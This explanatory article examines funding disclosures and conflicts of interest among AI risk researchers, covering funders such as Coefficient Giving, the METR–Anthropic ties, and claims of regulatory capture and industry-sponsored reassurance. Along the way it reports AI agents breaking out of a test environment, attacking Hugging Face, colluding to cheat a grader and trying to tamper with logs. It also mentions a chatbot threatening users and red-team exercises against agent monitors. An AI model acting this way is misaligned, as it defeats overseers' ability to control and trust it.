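# Funding Disclosures and Conflicts of Interest in Judging the Credibility of AI Risk Researchers

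## Conflicts of interest and who pays for research on AI risk

AI risk research is research and evaluation concerning severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as harm from systems that escape their developers' control or help an attacker build a weapon. Charitable foundations, AI companies and governments pay for much of it. Few people outside the field can check the results, so arguments about whether to believe a finding often become arguments about who paid for it. Some critics say that billionaires and AI companies fund the warnings, while others say that companies with products to sell are behind the reassurances. Both complaints allege a conflict of interest, a concept that writers on medical research discussed at length before anyone applied it to AI.

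An incident in 2026 shows how this issue reaches ordinary readers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of what had gone wrong, and two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), summarized the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on OpenAI's hacking test. Over the following days, they worked together to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

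Readers of that summary cannot test it, because they lack the access that Greenblatt and two METR researchers had during their six days on OpenAI's premises. TNW, a technology news site, reported in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder with a long-standing concern about AI, awarded Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025. A reader who learns this may well believe the finding a little less, even though the facts about the agents are the same.

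### What counts as a conflict

The standard definition of conflicts of interest comes from a report by the US Institute of Medicine, which described them as "circumstances that create a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence "professional judgments or actions regarding a primary interest". *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition for its experiments. Primary interests include the integrity of research and the protection of students and patients. Secondary interests are personal and professional concerns. Money is the usual example, but a chance to help a friend or avoid some harm would also count.

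Besley and colleagues stress that a conflict of interest exists before anyone behaves badly, and may exist even if no one ever does. For example, a judge whose brother is on trial has a conflict before she has ruled on anything.

By this definition Redwood has a conflict, as does almost anyone who does research for a living. Its staff's primary interest is an accurate account of what the agents did, and a secondary interest is the next grant. Coefficient Giving reports in its 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that two of its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The same entry mentions the Hugging Face investigation.

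Redwood's tie to OpenAI would, if anything, bias the report in the opposite direction. OpenAI brought in the investigators and set the period under study, 7 to 13 July. An investigator who hoped to be invited back might go easy on the company. One suspicious reader could argue from the grant that the report exaggerates the danger, and another could argue from the access that it is too mild, but neither has yet shown that anyone slanted the text.

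In a funding disclosure, researchers or publishers state who paid for a piece of work and what other ties the authors have. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, publishes a detailed one. Its web page *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount and the month. Coefficient has given Epoch about $47.8 million since June 2022, or about 96 per cent of the total value of donations with stated amounts. Its latest grant, of $22,732,096, dates from October 2026. Epoch also lists its contracts and collaborations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, and discloses that it keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

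A conflict-of-interest cue is any sign of a conflict that a reader uses to judge a source, whether it comes from a disclosure, a journalist or an opponent. TNW's headline was such a cue. The grant behind it was already in public grant records, but hardly any newspaper reader would have looked there. Unlike a disclosure, which can be complete and go unread, a cue has by definition reached somebody, and the person who passed it on often chose which ties to mention.

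### Why readers look at the payer

Finding out who pays Redwood takes a minute, while checking the Hugging Face findings would take many days, access to OpenAI's records and the skill to interpret them. Besley and colleagues, who found that an industry partner makes research look less fair to the public, suggest that people use information about the partners as a rule of thumb when they lack the time or ability to assess a study's scientific merits. They assumed this mechanism without testing it, but it fits earlier research they cite. That research found that fair procedures make little difference to people who regard the right outcome as morally settled, and such people do not need a rule of thumb.

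Judging a claim by its source is reasonable. Patients do this whenever they take a doctor's word for what a drug does. But a reader can distrust a source for two different reasons, and funding is directly relevant to only one of them.

Readers may doubt researchers' competence to get the right answer, or their motive to report it once they have it. In the Hugging Face case, someone who doubts competence will ask whether six days were enough, or whether something important fell outside the week that OpenAI marked out. Someone who doubts motive will ask what Redwood stands to lose if it displeases Coefficient or OpenAI. Another six months of work would not reassure a reader who thinks that Redwood tells its funder what the funder wants to hear, and returning the grant would not address the concern that six days were too few.

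In practice, people may not separate the two doubts. Besley and colleagues asked members of the public to rate hypothetical research partnerships on seven statements, including that the partners would "draw on the best available evidence", that they would hide findings that did not support their organisations, and that they would slant the research to suit industry. The answers were highly consistent across the statements (a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum), so respondents who suspected concealment also tended to expect a poor use of evidence. None of the statements was directly about skill, so this is only weak evidence that people combine the two doubts. It is still a reason to be careful when somebody moves from "they are paid by X" to "their work is bad".

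### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder of AI risk research, Open Philanthropy, became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so papers from before and after that date acknowledge the same organisation under different names. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) named as its founding partner Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and said it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Other donors now supply a growing share. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that these donors contributed over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all its causes in 2025.

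About a third of that year's total went to AI. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", meaning the training and recruitment of people for the field. It then committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One grant of $160 million, its largest ever for AI safety, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a higher estimate of $400 million for 2025. Its compiler added up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, so the two totals probably cover different sets of grants, and the funder's own number is safer to quote.

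Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, has never hidden its view of AI risk. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, its 2025 invitation to apply for about $40 million, opens with the view that people should prepare for AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. It calls the reasons for expecting such goals "plausible (but not conclusive)". The call lists 21 research areas, stars the funder's favourites, and acknowledges that the selection leans towards subjects its evaluators already knew. Proposals in three areas, including conceptual work on the risks themselves, had to meet a high standard. Critics see a funder choosing who will examine its own beliefs. Their objection does not assume that any grantee is dishonest.

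Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives most of its grants to work on reducing existential risk from AI. The only total for this funding comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses. Tallinn's declared priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, so critics can point to his policy programme as well as his beliefs.

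The same few funders support several research groups. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters included Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. All three are also among Epoch's donors. METR is a partial exception because it does not name Coefficient among the donors on its website, though it credits Schmidt Sciences, recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and many others.

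Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, support research in more varied ways. Some of the support is ordinary grants. OpenAI, for example, announced a grant of about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, an international research funding programme, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Laboratories also employ their own safety researchers, whose salaries, and often shares, depend on the firm whose products they assess.

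Laboratories also give outside researchers free use of their models, which is valuable even though it is not a cash payment. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies measure use of a model). METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free access as an example. Her other example was that METR was then open to donations from individual laboratory employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR has since ruled out gifts from employees of frontier companies.

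Government funding can be hard to separate from other funding. The UK's AI Security Institute set up The Alignment Project, whose total funding it put at £27 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of that. A researcher who truthfully reports a government grant may therefore be partly funded by an AI lab. The Institute also donates to METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance.

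Universities pay academic salaries, but much of the money for research projects comes from outside funders. Open Philanthropy's 2025 funding call, for example, offered start-up money for new academic laboratories. Industry political groups differ from these funders because they work to influence elections and legislation, and critics suspect them of promoting whatever research favours light regulation.

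As of October 2026 the main payers, and the interests that critics ascribe to them, were these:

| Payer | What it provides | Date | Interest that critics allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | $168 million; $351 million; on track for over $1 billion, by Coefficient Giving's own count | 2024; 2025; 2026 | A prior belief in catastrophic risk, and so a preference for researchers who share it |
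| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million in 89 grants, as estimated in the *AI safety funder bulletin* | 2025 | Support for Tallinn's programme of restrictions on AI |
| Frontier laboratories: grants | About £5.6 million from OpenAI to The Alignment Project | First round of awards | Goodwill, and a say in which questions get studied |
| Frontier laboratories: free model access | Tokens for METR and others | Continuing | Researchers' fear of losing the access |
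| Frontier laboratories: in-house teams | Salaries, often with shares | Continuing | The company's sales and share price |
| Governments | The Alignment Project, £27 million including partners' money, according to UK AISI | First 60 awards | National advantage, and good relations with AI companies |
| Universities | Academic posts and facilities | Continuing | Prestige and outside grant income |
| Industry political groups | Campaign and lobbying money | Continuing | Lighter regulation |

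Foundation funding and laboratory funding may not stay separate for long. Berger expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go ahead with their planned stock-market listings. TNW traces the figure to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, and paying out a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. TNW argues that the budget for scrutinising AI companies would then depend on the companies' own value, so a crash in AI shares would cut it when scrutiny was most needed. In response to the perception of closeness to Anthropic, Berger said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He presented the $40 billion as a projection, and nobody has yet committed the money.

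## The charge that AI risk research is paid for by billionaires and AI companies

Critics who say that billionaires and AI companies pay for AI risk research may mean any of three things. Some mean that wealthy believers in AI catastrophe fund the research, jobs and journalism that spread their belief. Some object that a donor owns shares in the laboratories whose safety his grantees assess. Others say that the laboratories themselves promote the warnings, because frightened governments will pass rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. These accusations need different evidence and are hard to reconcile. Someone who only wants to spread a belief has no reason to spare Anthropic, the laboratory that comes up most often in these disputes, from criticism, and a donor protecting Anthropic shares would seem to have little reason to pay people who want the company to slow down.

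### Donors who buy an ideology

This charge could be right even if everyone involved is honest and nobody is greedy. Suppose a wealthy couple believe that AI could end humanity, and fund people who take that possibility seriously. Some of those people write papers, some advise senators, and some teach students who will later do both. A senator who hears the same warning from a think tank, a university centre and her own adviser may conclude that independent experts agree, even though the same couple funds all three. She seldom hears from researchers who think the danger is small, because they have no such backing.

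The Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. The first group of fellows received nearly $3 million in funding. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Bordelon also listed much larger Open Philanthropy grants to institutions that advise Congress. The think tank RAND received $15.5 million in April and May 2023, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million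 in 2021. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million a few months before it organised a public letter on the risk of human extinction.

Fortune's newsletter soon said this influence was wielded "covertly" (Lazzaro 2023). That word is too strong for the fellowships, since Bordelon found several of the placements on Horizon's own website. It better fits what Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, did in April 2023. He circulated a plan for compulsory licences for advanced AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND told Bordelon that the document was not yet final and that Open Philanthropy's grants had no bearing on its recommendations.

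The timing partly supports RAND. Its AI grant came in the same month as Alstott's email, and he had already pitched the plan in Congress by then, so the grant is very unlikely to have given him the idea. More plausibly, the funder chose an institution whose people already agreed with it. When companies do this, it is called industrial selection, and it can bias a field without changing what any one researcher says.

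Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied choosing fellows by belief. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen for concern about long-term risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said that ideological diversity was valued and no particular worldview was expected. It shows that the funder hoped for like-minded applicants, but not that fellows had to share its beliefs.

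Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared instead that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University added that Congress might give AI its attention only once. Both could be right even if every paper Open Philanthropy funded were sound, because they object to its influence over which questions get asked. Zwetsloot answered that Congress lacks technical staff and is at the mercy of corporate lobbyists without them.

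Critics have since made a similar argument about journalism. In June 2026 they attacked the grants of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and in September Bass (2026), a Substack author, accused the center of publishing "AI Doom" articles in The Verge, Science, Time and other outlets. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and Coefficient's grant archive records $3.7 million in two direct awards, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Tarbell says that donors have no control over its reporting. To show otherwise, a critic would need to identify a story that was changed or dropped to please a donor, and Bass names none. The outlets' own editors would also have had to accept the interference.

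Coefficient's $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research is a harder case, because Redwood produced a finding that people are asked to believe. Berger defended the arrangement in an interview that TNW reported, arguing that philanthropy can move faster than government, that the laboratories should not regulate themselves, and that public AI safety institutes in Britain and America have struggled to keep their staff. Those reasons explain why a donor might pay for the investigation, but they don't address the worry that the investigators and their funder were already alarmed about AI. A better answer to that worry is that OpenAI, which holds the records and had a strong interest in disputing any exaggeration, published its own account describing the same attack.

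In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student publication, went much further, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. The article's timeline starts with the Hugging Face disclosure in July, followed by bills in Congress and an open letter from 1,300 laboratory employees. METR and Redwood published their report in August. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development.

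The article links these events mostly through acquaintance: accounts on the movement's web forum, former employers, former housemates, and in one case a former girlfriend. A few of these ties bear on the investigation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, used to work at Coefficient. METR also now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who took part for Redwood, among its technical staff, so the two organisations are closer than a reader of a joint report might assume. Most of the other ties are irrelevant to whether the agents did what the report describes.

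The article's best evidence of planning is that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his own announcement. Coxon evidently arranged the publicity in advance, as people often do, but that does not connect his resignation to a donor. The Stanford Review challenges none of the investigation's technical findings and concedes that the proposed slowdown might reduce the risk.

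### Donors who own shares in the laboratories

Auditors have strict rules about this kind of conflict, and the reasoning behind them applies even when no one is corrupt. If a donor's wealth rises with a company's share price, and the donor pays the people who assess that company, the assessors have a reason to avoid findings that would lower the price, even if the donor never mentions it.

Bordelon had already described such ties in 2023. Dustin Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He promised that any returns would go to his philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board but had no financial interest in the company, according to Levine. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic,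 according to Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF*.

These ties became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier laboratory give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and named METR as a suitable evaluator. Two days later Bass published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He claimed that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, that those shares now made up most of its portfolio, and that Good Ventures was the main funder of a network that included METR. He argued that METR therefore could not harm Anthropic without putting its own funding at risk. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll", he wrote. Protos reported that the post drew nearly five million views, but said that it had not verified the allegations.

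Moskovitz and Tuna did invest in Anthropic. In a New York Times article reproduced in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), a spokesman, Mike Levine, says that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. He declined to name the nonprofit. Levine had answered Politico's questions for Open Philanthropy three years earlier.

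It is still unclear which nonprofit holds the shares. Moskovitz has said they are "entirely in our foundation", and Berger has said they did not go to Coefficient, according to Protos. Good Ventures is the obvious candidate. Its latest available tax filing lists assets of $10.1 billion, but it groups private investments under general headings and does not mention Anthropic. Bass may have guessed correctly, but he presents his guess as a fact.

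Bass also presents the stake's highest possible value as its actual value. According to Protos, Forbes estimated the donated stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. At the company's private valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 per cent is $7.7 billion, the figure in Bass's post. Even at that value, the shares would probably not be most of Good Ventures' portfolio. They would make up a little under 45 per cent if the foundation owns them all and its other assets are still worth around $10 billion.

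The most important claim is that this money reaches METR, and the evidence for it is thin. The donor list on METR's website names neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. However, the list is openly incomplete and includes pooled funds, through which a donor can give without being named. Protos says in its later article that both organisations support METR, but gives no source.

METR's other known income does not settle the matter. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced METR's first large sum, about $17 million through that collaborative funding scheme. METR's *Updates* records a further $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. Protos doubled that to an annual rate of $142 million, which assumes METR can raise money at the same pace all year. Neither Bass nor Protos says how much of the $71 million, if any, came from Moskovitz.

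METR's predecessor also took $1.25 million from the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who went to prison for fraud. METR gave the money back in 2024, saying it morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, so it is not on Anthropic's payroll in the ordinary sense. According to its conflict-of-interest policy, it has also never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company. But METR does depend on free model access, which a laboratory could end if it disliked a report. Barnes wrote that several laboratories provide this access for METR's research even when METR is not evaluating their systems.

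Access looks like a more serious weakness than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take back every power METR has over it. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with laboratory staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told Amodei to stop pretending that METR was independent.

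In October Anthropic disclosed some terms of the arrangement. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, though the company can redact some material, including customer data and certain details of its models' design. This addresses the fear that Anthropic would suppress an unwelcome report, but it doesn't answer Gyges's objection, because Anthropic still decides whether METR comes back.

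METR's publications allow a rough test of Bass's theory. If METR were protecting Anthropic's share price, it would probably treat Anthropic more gently than OpenAI. METR lists a three-week attempt in March 2026 to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, which found "several novel vulnerabilities". An exercise of the same length at OpenAI in October, carried out with Redwood, found "a number of" them. Two exercises cannot rule out favouritism, but they give no sign of it. Bass could answer that alarming findings also help Anthropic by advertising how powerful its models are. In that case, nothing METR published, whether praise or criticism, could count against his theory.

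A careful version of this accusation would leave out METR. It is public knowledge that Coefficient supports Redwood and Epoch AI, that Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money, and that what Moskovitz calls "our foundation" holds billions of dollars in Anthropic shares. Moskovitz points out that he will gain nothing personally, but he still has a motive to want a high share price, because it affects how much the couple can give to causes they care about. His public statements do not suggest that he is trying to raise it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the Times quoted him saying that the company and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing".

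That dependence could soon spread well beyond one couple. Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year in new giving is very sensitive to share prices, and TNW reports that the total could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out a larger share. The total could also fall quickly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, but by 25 November they had fallen to $82.79, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The same percentage drop from the first-day close would take about $1.1 billion off a $7.7 billion stake, roughly what Coefficient directed to all its causes in 2025.

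Still, no single evaluator has much effect on the price of a company that large. Researchers who worry about their next grant have more reason to fear annoying the donor than affecting that price, and this donor is asking the company to slow down.

### Laboratories that pay for warnings

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In the case of AI, the argument is that a licensing system would favour companies that already have lawyers, safety teams and billions of dollars, and would shut out newcomers without them. Research that frightens legislators makes licences look necessary. The companies may sincerely believe in the danger and still profit from licensing, so evidence of their sincerity does not refute the charge.

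Raji made this argument to Bordelon in 2023, saying that only a few companies could cope with licensing and that it would entrench them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then urged Congress to adopt it. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. (Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

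That October, Sacks responded to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Amodei rejected the accusation and said he agreed with Vance about making AI beneficial, and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic.

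Regulatory capture explains the research only if laboratory money produces the warnings, the warnings lead to laws, and the laws favour the laboratories. Laboratories pay their own safety staff and support some outside work. But foundations paid for nearly all the research and staffing that Politico described, and neither METR's main funder nor Redwood's is a laboratory. Many of the warnings are also older than the companies. The accusation is therefore much more plausible about what the companies say on their own behalf than about the independent research they cite.

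People disagree about whether the laws would favour the laboratories. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. Bordelon reported that many experts disputed this because the rules would also decide who may become a leading company. In June 2023, two years before Sacks accused Anthropic of capture, Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Critics thought licensing was the rule that would help Anthropic most.

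In October 2026, somebody leaked an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, a bill already before Congress, and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Anthropic was warning of disaster while drafting national rules for itself, as the theory of regulatory capture predicts. But the bill fits poorly with Sacks's version of that theory, in which Anthropic was the force behind the state laws. The bill is easier to explain if Anthropic wants some regulation and would prefer to write it.

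Anthropic's stock-market listing added to the suspicion. The company filed for the listing on 26 October, weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, and told investors that one risk was that its models might threaten human existence, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026). This disclosure is weak evidence of either a marketing plan or a confession, because companies put alarming possibilities in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The sale is more informative. It raised more than $80 billion, and the seven founders sold nearly $2 billion of their own shares, so the warnings evidently did not deter investors.

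OpenAI suspected a rival of paying its critics. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company subpoenaed Encode, a small AI safety nonprofit, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who made the subpoenas public in October. Encode had opposed OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and helped draft SB 53, a California AI safety bill. OpenAI asked who funded Encode and whether the nonprofit had been in contact with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and owns a competing laboratory. The question was fair, because Musk would have had an obvious commercial motive to fund attacks on OpenAI.

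According to The Decoder, Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation and said publicly that Musk had neither funded Encode nor ever spoken to it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied trying to intimidate anyone and described the requests as a routine part of the case against Musk. These accounts contain no evidence that Musk funded Encode. A year later, The Stanford Review found two of Encode's backers, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, on the group's public list of supporters. The article connects both with the billionaire Jaan Tallinn.

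## The charge that reassuring research serves the AI companies that pay for it

AI companies would earn less from a model if rules required them to test it for months before release, register it with a government or pay for the damage it does. Anything that persuades legislators to delay such rules is therefore valuable to the companies, and an academic paper is more persuasive than a company's own assurances. The paper only has to leave legislators thinking that the safety of AI is an open question, not prove that AI is safe.

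This motive is simpler than the one behind regulatory capture, because a company that pays for reassurance benefits as soon as a bill fails.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write that industries promoted biased science in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, then said there was too little evidence to act. They fear the same will happen with AI, where a legislature that waits to observe a catastrophe will act too late. To illustrate the parallel, they print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the sources. The quotations come from a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, members of Congress opposing a California AI bill in 2024, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

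The quotations are hard to tell apart, but someone who correctly thought the evidence for a danger was weak would say much the same thing, so the resemblance doesn't show who is right about AI. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with their systems. They object when people use it as an argument against requirements to register, test and report, because those requirements would supply the missing evidence.

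### How companies could influence research

Employment is the most direct tie between researchers and AI companies. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots. Almost 28 per cent had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. These figures measure how common the tie is, not which way it sways researchers' conclusions. Most such papers have nothing to do with catastrophe, and a laboratory employee who writes about deceptive models is counted the same way as one who calls the danger exaggerated.

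Employers have more obvious power over what their researchers leave unpublished. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that company scientists generally sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. As one example, they say Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. Google said she had resigned. Casper and colleagues add the case of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies do sometimes publish such reports, as OpenAI did on the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders cannot count the findings that companies withhold.

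Employees who own shares also gain if the public believes the products are safe. Philosophers have begun to worry about such ties in their own field. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* is about an open letter, with more than 150 signatories, that asks philosophy journals to make authors disclose links to the AI industry.

Technology companies also give grants to researchers who have never worked for a company. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared this funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. As an analogy for the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they asked readers to imagine more than 10,000 health researchers at a conference on tobacco that tobacco companies had largely paid for, where many of the speakers had tobacco grants. In the computer science departments they examined, a large majority of the academics had at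 some time worked for a big technology company or accepted funding from one.

The comparison with tobacco shows that an industry can fund respectable scientists for decades while its products kill people. It is weaker evidence about the motives of AI companies. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release their files, and there is no similar archive on grants to AI researchers.

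A company can also practise industrial selection, which means paying for sound research into some other cause of the harm. Coca-Cola, for example, funded research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. An AI company could likewise fund good studies of how criminals misuse chatbots but none of how its own training methods go wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give no example of an AI company doing this.

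Researchers can also depend on AI companies in a less obvious way, for computing power. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that research on language models needs more data and computation than most universities can afford, which makes academics vulnerable to the companies that have both. As with METR's free tokens, researchers who will need the same help next year have a reason to be tactful, which could lead them to soften a warning as easily as to offer reassurance.

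The best-documented way for companies to influence research is through access to data, though the evidence comes from social media. For a large study of the 2020 US election, Meta gave selected academics access to Facebook and Instagram but had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced how much of it users saw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory only while someone measures the pollution. The researchers' papers did not mention the measures when they came out, so journal editors and reviewers could not take them into account.

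ANU Reporter (2024), a university magazine, repeated the suggestion that Meta had changed its algorithms to manipulate the results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not allege that intent. A company expecting trouble around an election had another obvious reason to change its algorithms, and the results could mislead readers whatever the reason.

In the same study, whether a result counted as significant depended on the choice of statistical standard. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent, with a p-value of 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 15 times in 1,000. The researchers had tested many outcomes, which makes a fluke more likely, so they corrected the p-value to 0.076. This was above the usual limit of 0.05, and they reported no significant effect. An earlier Meta study of the benefits of Facebook had used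 a limit of 0.1, which this result would have met. Bak-Coleman and colleagues regard the contrast as a sign of bias in study design. But the correction was good practice, and the two papers have different authors and appeared 14 years apart, so the example is better evidence of flexible standards than of a company policy.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same team, checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or written papers with their employees. It found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but a reader could have spotted one in only 20 per cent. Ties were unusually common in research on people who share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave.

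One would expect this pattern if companies wanted scientists to study users instead of products. However, the authors say they cannot prove that industry money caused it. Their definition is also broad, since a paper about Twitter counts if one of its authors had recently written with a Microsoft researcher. Nobody seems to have done a similar count for research on catastrophic AI risk.

### The missing affiliations in an AI policy article

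The clearest failure to disclose in AI policy is in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which argued that evidence of AI risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before legislators adopt far-reaching measures. It appeared on 24 September 2024, while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later, saying that regulation had to rest on evidence and science.

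The article listed only a university or research institute for each of its seventeen authors. Casper and colleagues found that five of them also had ties to companies that future AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau, listed under McGill University, was Meta's vice president for AI research. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden". Pineau's job at Meta was known in the field, but a legislator reading the article might not have known about it.

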